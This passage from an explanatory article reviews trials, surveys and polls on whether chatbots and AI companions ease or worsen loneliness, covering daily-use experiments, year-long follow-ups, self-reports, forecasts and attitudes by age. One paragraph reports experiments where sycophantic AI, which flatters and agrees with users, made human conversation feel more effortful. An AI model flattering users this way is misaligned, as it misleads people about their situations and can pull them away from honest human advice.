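Someone who answers 6 to both questions and someone who answers 2 to both get the same score, although Replika helped one of them and harmed the other. The finding therefore suggests who is most open to influence, but not whether that influence is good.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive bot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did.

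The result surprised the researchers, who had thought AI might be as helpful as the human peer, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. It also seems to conflict with the 15-minute experiment, where a bot and a stranger did equally well. One difference is that a new student can meet the other person for coffee, or at least recognise them in a lecture hall, so conversations that are equally pleasant at the time can leave people with very different social prospects by the end of term.

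The best-known trial, by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, can't test the main fear because it had no comparison group without ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

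An early version of the paper reported modest advantages for the voices, but the revised version found no significant effects of any assigned condition. People who used ChatGPT longer each day did end up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. The differences were small for most participants, who averaged about five minutes a day. The researchers did not assign the extra time, so randomisation cannot rule out that some participants talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

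*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in France in early 2026. Half the participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group spent less time with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

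Much of the disagreement between these trials may come from their size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of confidence, a trial that compares two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people needs a true difference of about

*d* = 2.8 × √( 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ )

The last column below applies this formula, assuming equal groups where the group sizes are not known. Adjusting for people's starting levels would let every trial detect somewhat smaller differences.

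| Trial | Length | Chatbot compared with | Loneliness in the chatbot group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Reporting loneliness only | Lower just after chatting | 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | One-sentence journal | No clear difference | 0.40 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference | 0.41 |
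| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Usual routine | Higher | 0.05 |

The two trials that found no difference could easily have missed a harm or benefit as large as the relief people feel after a single chat. The French trial could detect effects too small for most people to notice, so it is better evidence of harm on average than of a large harm.

The trial is still the best evidence for the fear, because it measured dinners and time with friends as well as feelings. But the researchers asked ordinary adults to confide in AI every day, including people who had plenty of company and didn't want to confide in AI. Someone who seeks out a chatbot after a bereavement might react differently. The comparison group also had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of dwelling on one's troubles daily. Louis Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations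 may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination." Keeping a diary might do the same. Adding a group that kept a diary and another that called a friend would show how much of the harm is due to AI.

### A year of use

Two studies have followed people for about a year. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times. They found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

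The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) calls the result "a pretty clear no" on whether chatbots make people less lonely. The researchers are more careful, because their analysis was exploratory and the two measures disagree. They tracked events such as a breakup or a move, which could make someone both lonelier and more drawn to a chatbot. Smaller changes, like a friend who gradually stops replying, are harder to record.

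Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to continue, to use it for company and to tell it personal things.

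At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers multiply these two associations to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being is explained by time with people. For intensity of use, the result is roughly −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02. By this estimate, a person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower through spending less time with people, which is a very small difference.

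Zhang and colleagues say that heavier users had lower well-being mainly because they spent less time with people, but their estimates only weakly support this. After they accounted for time with people, an association of −0.06 remained. This was about three times as large as the part that time with people explained, although the remaining association could be due to chance. They also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether chatting crowded out users' friends or whether users turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original users never answered that survey.

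Average results may hide users who fare much worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. Companies most often offer AI friends to these people. They are also the people most likely to have been unhappy beforehand, so the finding is weak evidence that the companions cause harm, but a good reason to test this in a trial with them.

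### How relief and harm can both be real

A chatbot could relieve a user's loneliness every evening and still leave her lonelier over the year. Suppose a woman's usual loneliness is 40 on a 100-point scale, and each evening's chat lowers it by 6 points until she goes to bed. If the chats replace calls to friends, and her usual level rises by one point a week as a result, then after six weeks she will be as lonely after a chat as she used to be before one. She can still truthfully say that the chatbot makes her feel better, because each chat does help. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to a snack that satisfies for a moment.

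The weekly point in that example is invented, and calls to friends are only one thing a chatbot could displace. A chatbot might also change how those calls feel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments in which sycophantic AI, meaning AI that flatters and agrees with its users, had this effect. In one, 592 American adults discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then rated how much effort it would take to make a particular person in their lives understand. A sister who asks "But what did you say to him first?" may give better advice than the chatbot but be less pleasant to talk to.

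Dependence, which would make the pattern harder to escape, doesn't seem to be common. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence after a week with ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that word games proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the Replika trial ended. People assigned a chatbot by a researcher are probably less likely to become attached than people who download one because they are lonely. Still, about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had quit within the year.

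The short-term relief could also lead to more human contact. A shy student who feels calmer after a chat may find it easier to go to a party. No trial has found this on average, but it may be true of some people, and the small studies could not have detected a modest benefit.

### What users say about themselves

Most chatbot users notice no effect on their social or emotional lives. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 74% of users thought chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness, 16% thought they help, and 9% thought they hurt. Slightly more users said chatbots hurt their relationships than said they help them. Only 8% of users turn to chatbots for companionship, so we can't infer much about that group from the totals.

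In a May 2026 Verasight poll, 10% of adults said that talking to a chatbot had made their loneliness better, 5% said it had made it worse, 45% said it had made no difference and 40% had never talked to one. Among those who had talked to one, 17% said it had made their loneliness better, 8% said worse and 75% said it had made no difference. The poll had only 496 respondents, but the lead of "better" over "worse" is a little too large to be chance.

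Users who write app reviews are more enthusiastic. De Freitas and colleagues collected more than 14,000 reviews of Replika, about a fifth of which mentioned loneliness. Those reviews averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the rest. Disappointed users may have deleted the app without reviewing it.

Self-reports like these are more favourable than the French trial's results, but both can be right. People can tell whether a conversation was comforting, but not how the month would have gone without it. The French participants enjoyed their chats while their loneliness rose, so enjoyment is a poor guide to the long-term effect.

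### Do people predict their own reactions correctly?

People who refuse an AI companion are partly predicting how it would make them feel. De Freitas and colleagues tested such predictions in their 15-minute experiment by asking participants beforehand how lonely and disconnected they expected to feel.

| Activity | Expected | Actual | Size of error (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 43.6 | 34.5 | 0.47 |
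| Chatbot posing as a human | 37.7 | 25.6 | 0.63 |
| Another person | 36.3 | 32.9 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 | 0.43 |

Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Prejudice against AI can't be the whole reason, because they underestimated how much YouTube would help by almost as much. They were also pleasantly surprised by the bot when they thought it was a person, which suggests it was better at conversation than they expected anyone online to be. In an earlier survey of 42 people about how they cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion. That was in the first months of ChatGPT, and people who have now used chatbots for years may guess more accurately.

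These forecasts covered only 15 minutes. Over a month, people may make the opposite mistake and expect too much from something that feels good each day. The psychologists who ran the student trial expected the chatbot to match a human peer over two weeks, and it did not. So a person who says "it wouldn't help me" may be right about the long term, even if a single conversation would help. The forecasts also leave out objections unrelated to mood, such as the belief that an AI can't care about a user in return.

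### Does experience soften rejection?

In a separate study of why people resist AI companions, De Freitas and colleagues found that a good conversation can make people more accepting of them, though it didn't convince participants that an AI could care. Whether the same happens outside a laboratory is less clear. If experience reliably made people more accepting, the groups that use chatbots most should be the most hopeful about AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how AI will affect them personally over the next 20 years.

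| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on themselves | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian adults (English speakers) | 70% | 41% | 20% |
| Upper-income adults | 66% | 34% | 24% |
| Adults under 30 | 66% | 20% | 37% |
| Adults 65 and over | 23% | 17% | 28% |

Upper-income adults and adults under 30 are equally likely to use chatbots, but they have nearly opposite expectations of how AI will affect their lives. Those expectations must therefore depend on much more than whether people have tried it. Income is one likely influence. A well-paid 50-year-old manager may see AI as a tool that makes work easier, while a 22-year-old looking for a first job may see it as a competitor. The next 20 years also cover most of the younger person's career.

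Greater familiarity with AI seems to make more people optimistic about it without reducing the share who are pessimistic. Among people who have heard a lot about AI, 29% expect it to be good for them, compared with 17% of those who have heard a little, but 31% of each group expect it to be bad for them. The difference comes mostly from people who are unsure, who make up 12% of those who have heard a lot and 24% of those who have heard a little.

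Young adults have become almost as worried about AI as people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots far less. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that the older group was 19 percentage points more likely than adults under 30 to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, but only four points more likely in June 2026.

Bad experiences with chatbots as friends probably don't explain much of this, because young and older users say nearly the same things about their relationships. Creativity may matter more. A quarter of adults under 30 say that chatbots help their creativity and 20% say that chatbots hurt it, a much closer balance than in older groups. Many students and young workers also use AI because everyone around them does, and they may resent it while relying on it. The membership of Pew's age groups also changes over time, since someone who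 was 28 in 2021 is now counted among people in their thirties. To find out whether using chatbots changes people's attitudes, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first conversation with one, or randomly assign some of them to start later.

### The evidence on children

All of these trials recruited adults or university students. Evidence on younger people comes mainly from surveys, such as Gallup's, and parents' accounts of AI toys. The experiments with an AI-supported video character involved preschoolers, but learning from a video is very different from having an AI toy as a best friend.

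Results from adults may not apply to young children. Adults in the French trial already knew how to make up after a quarrel or wait for a turn to speak, and a month of chatbot conversations would not have made them forget. A four-year-old is still learning these things, mostly from other people. If an always agreeable AI toy slowed that learning, the effect might not appear until the child started school, long after a four-week trial had ended. The toy could also give a lonely or anxious child useful practice in talking. There is little evidence for either possibility.

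A trial with children is harder to justify, because researchers who suspect that a product is harmful can't easily give it to children at random. They could instead recruit families who have already decided to buy an AI toy and pay a randomly chosen half to wait six months. They could measure the toy's effect by observing how children in both groups play with others before the wait ends, without giving any child a toy that the parents had not already chosen.
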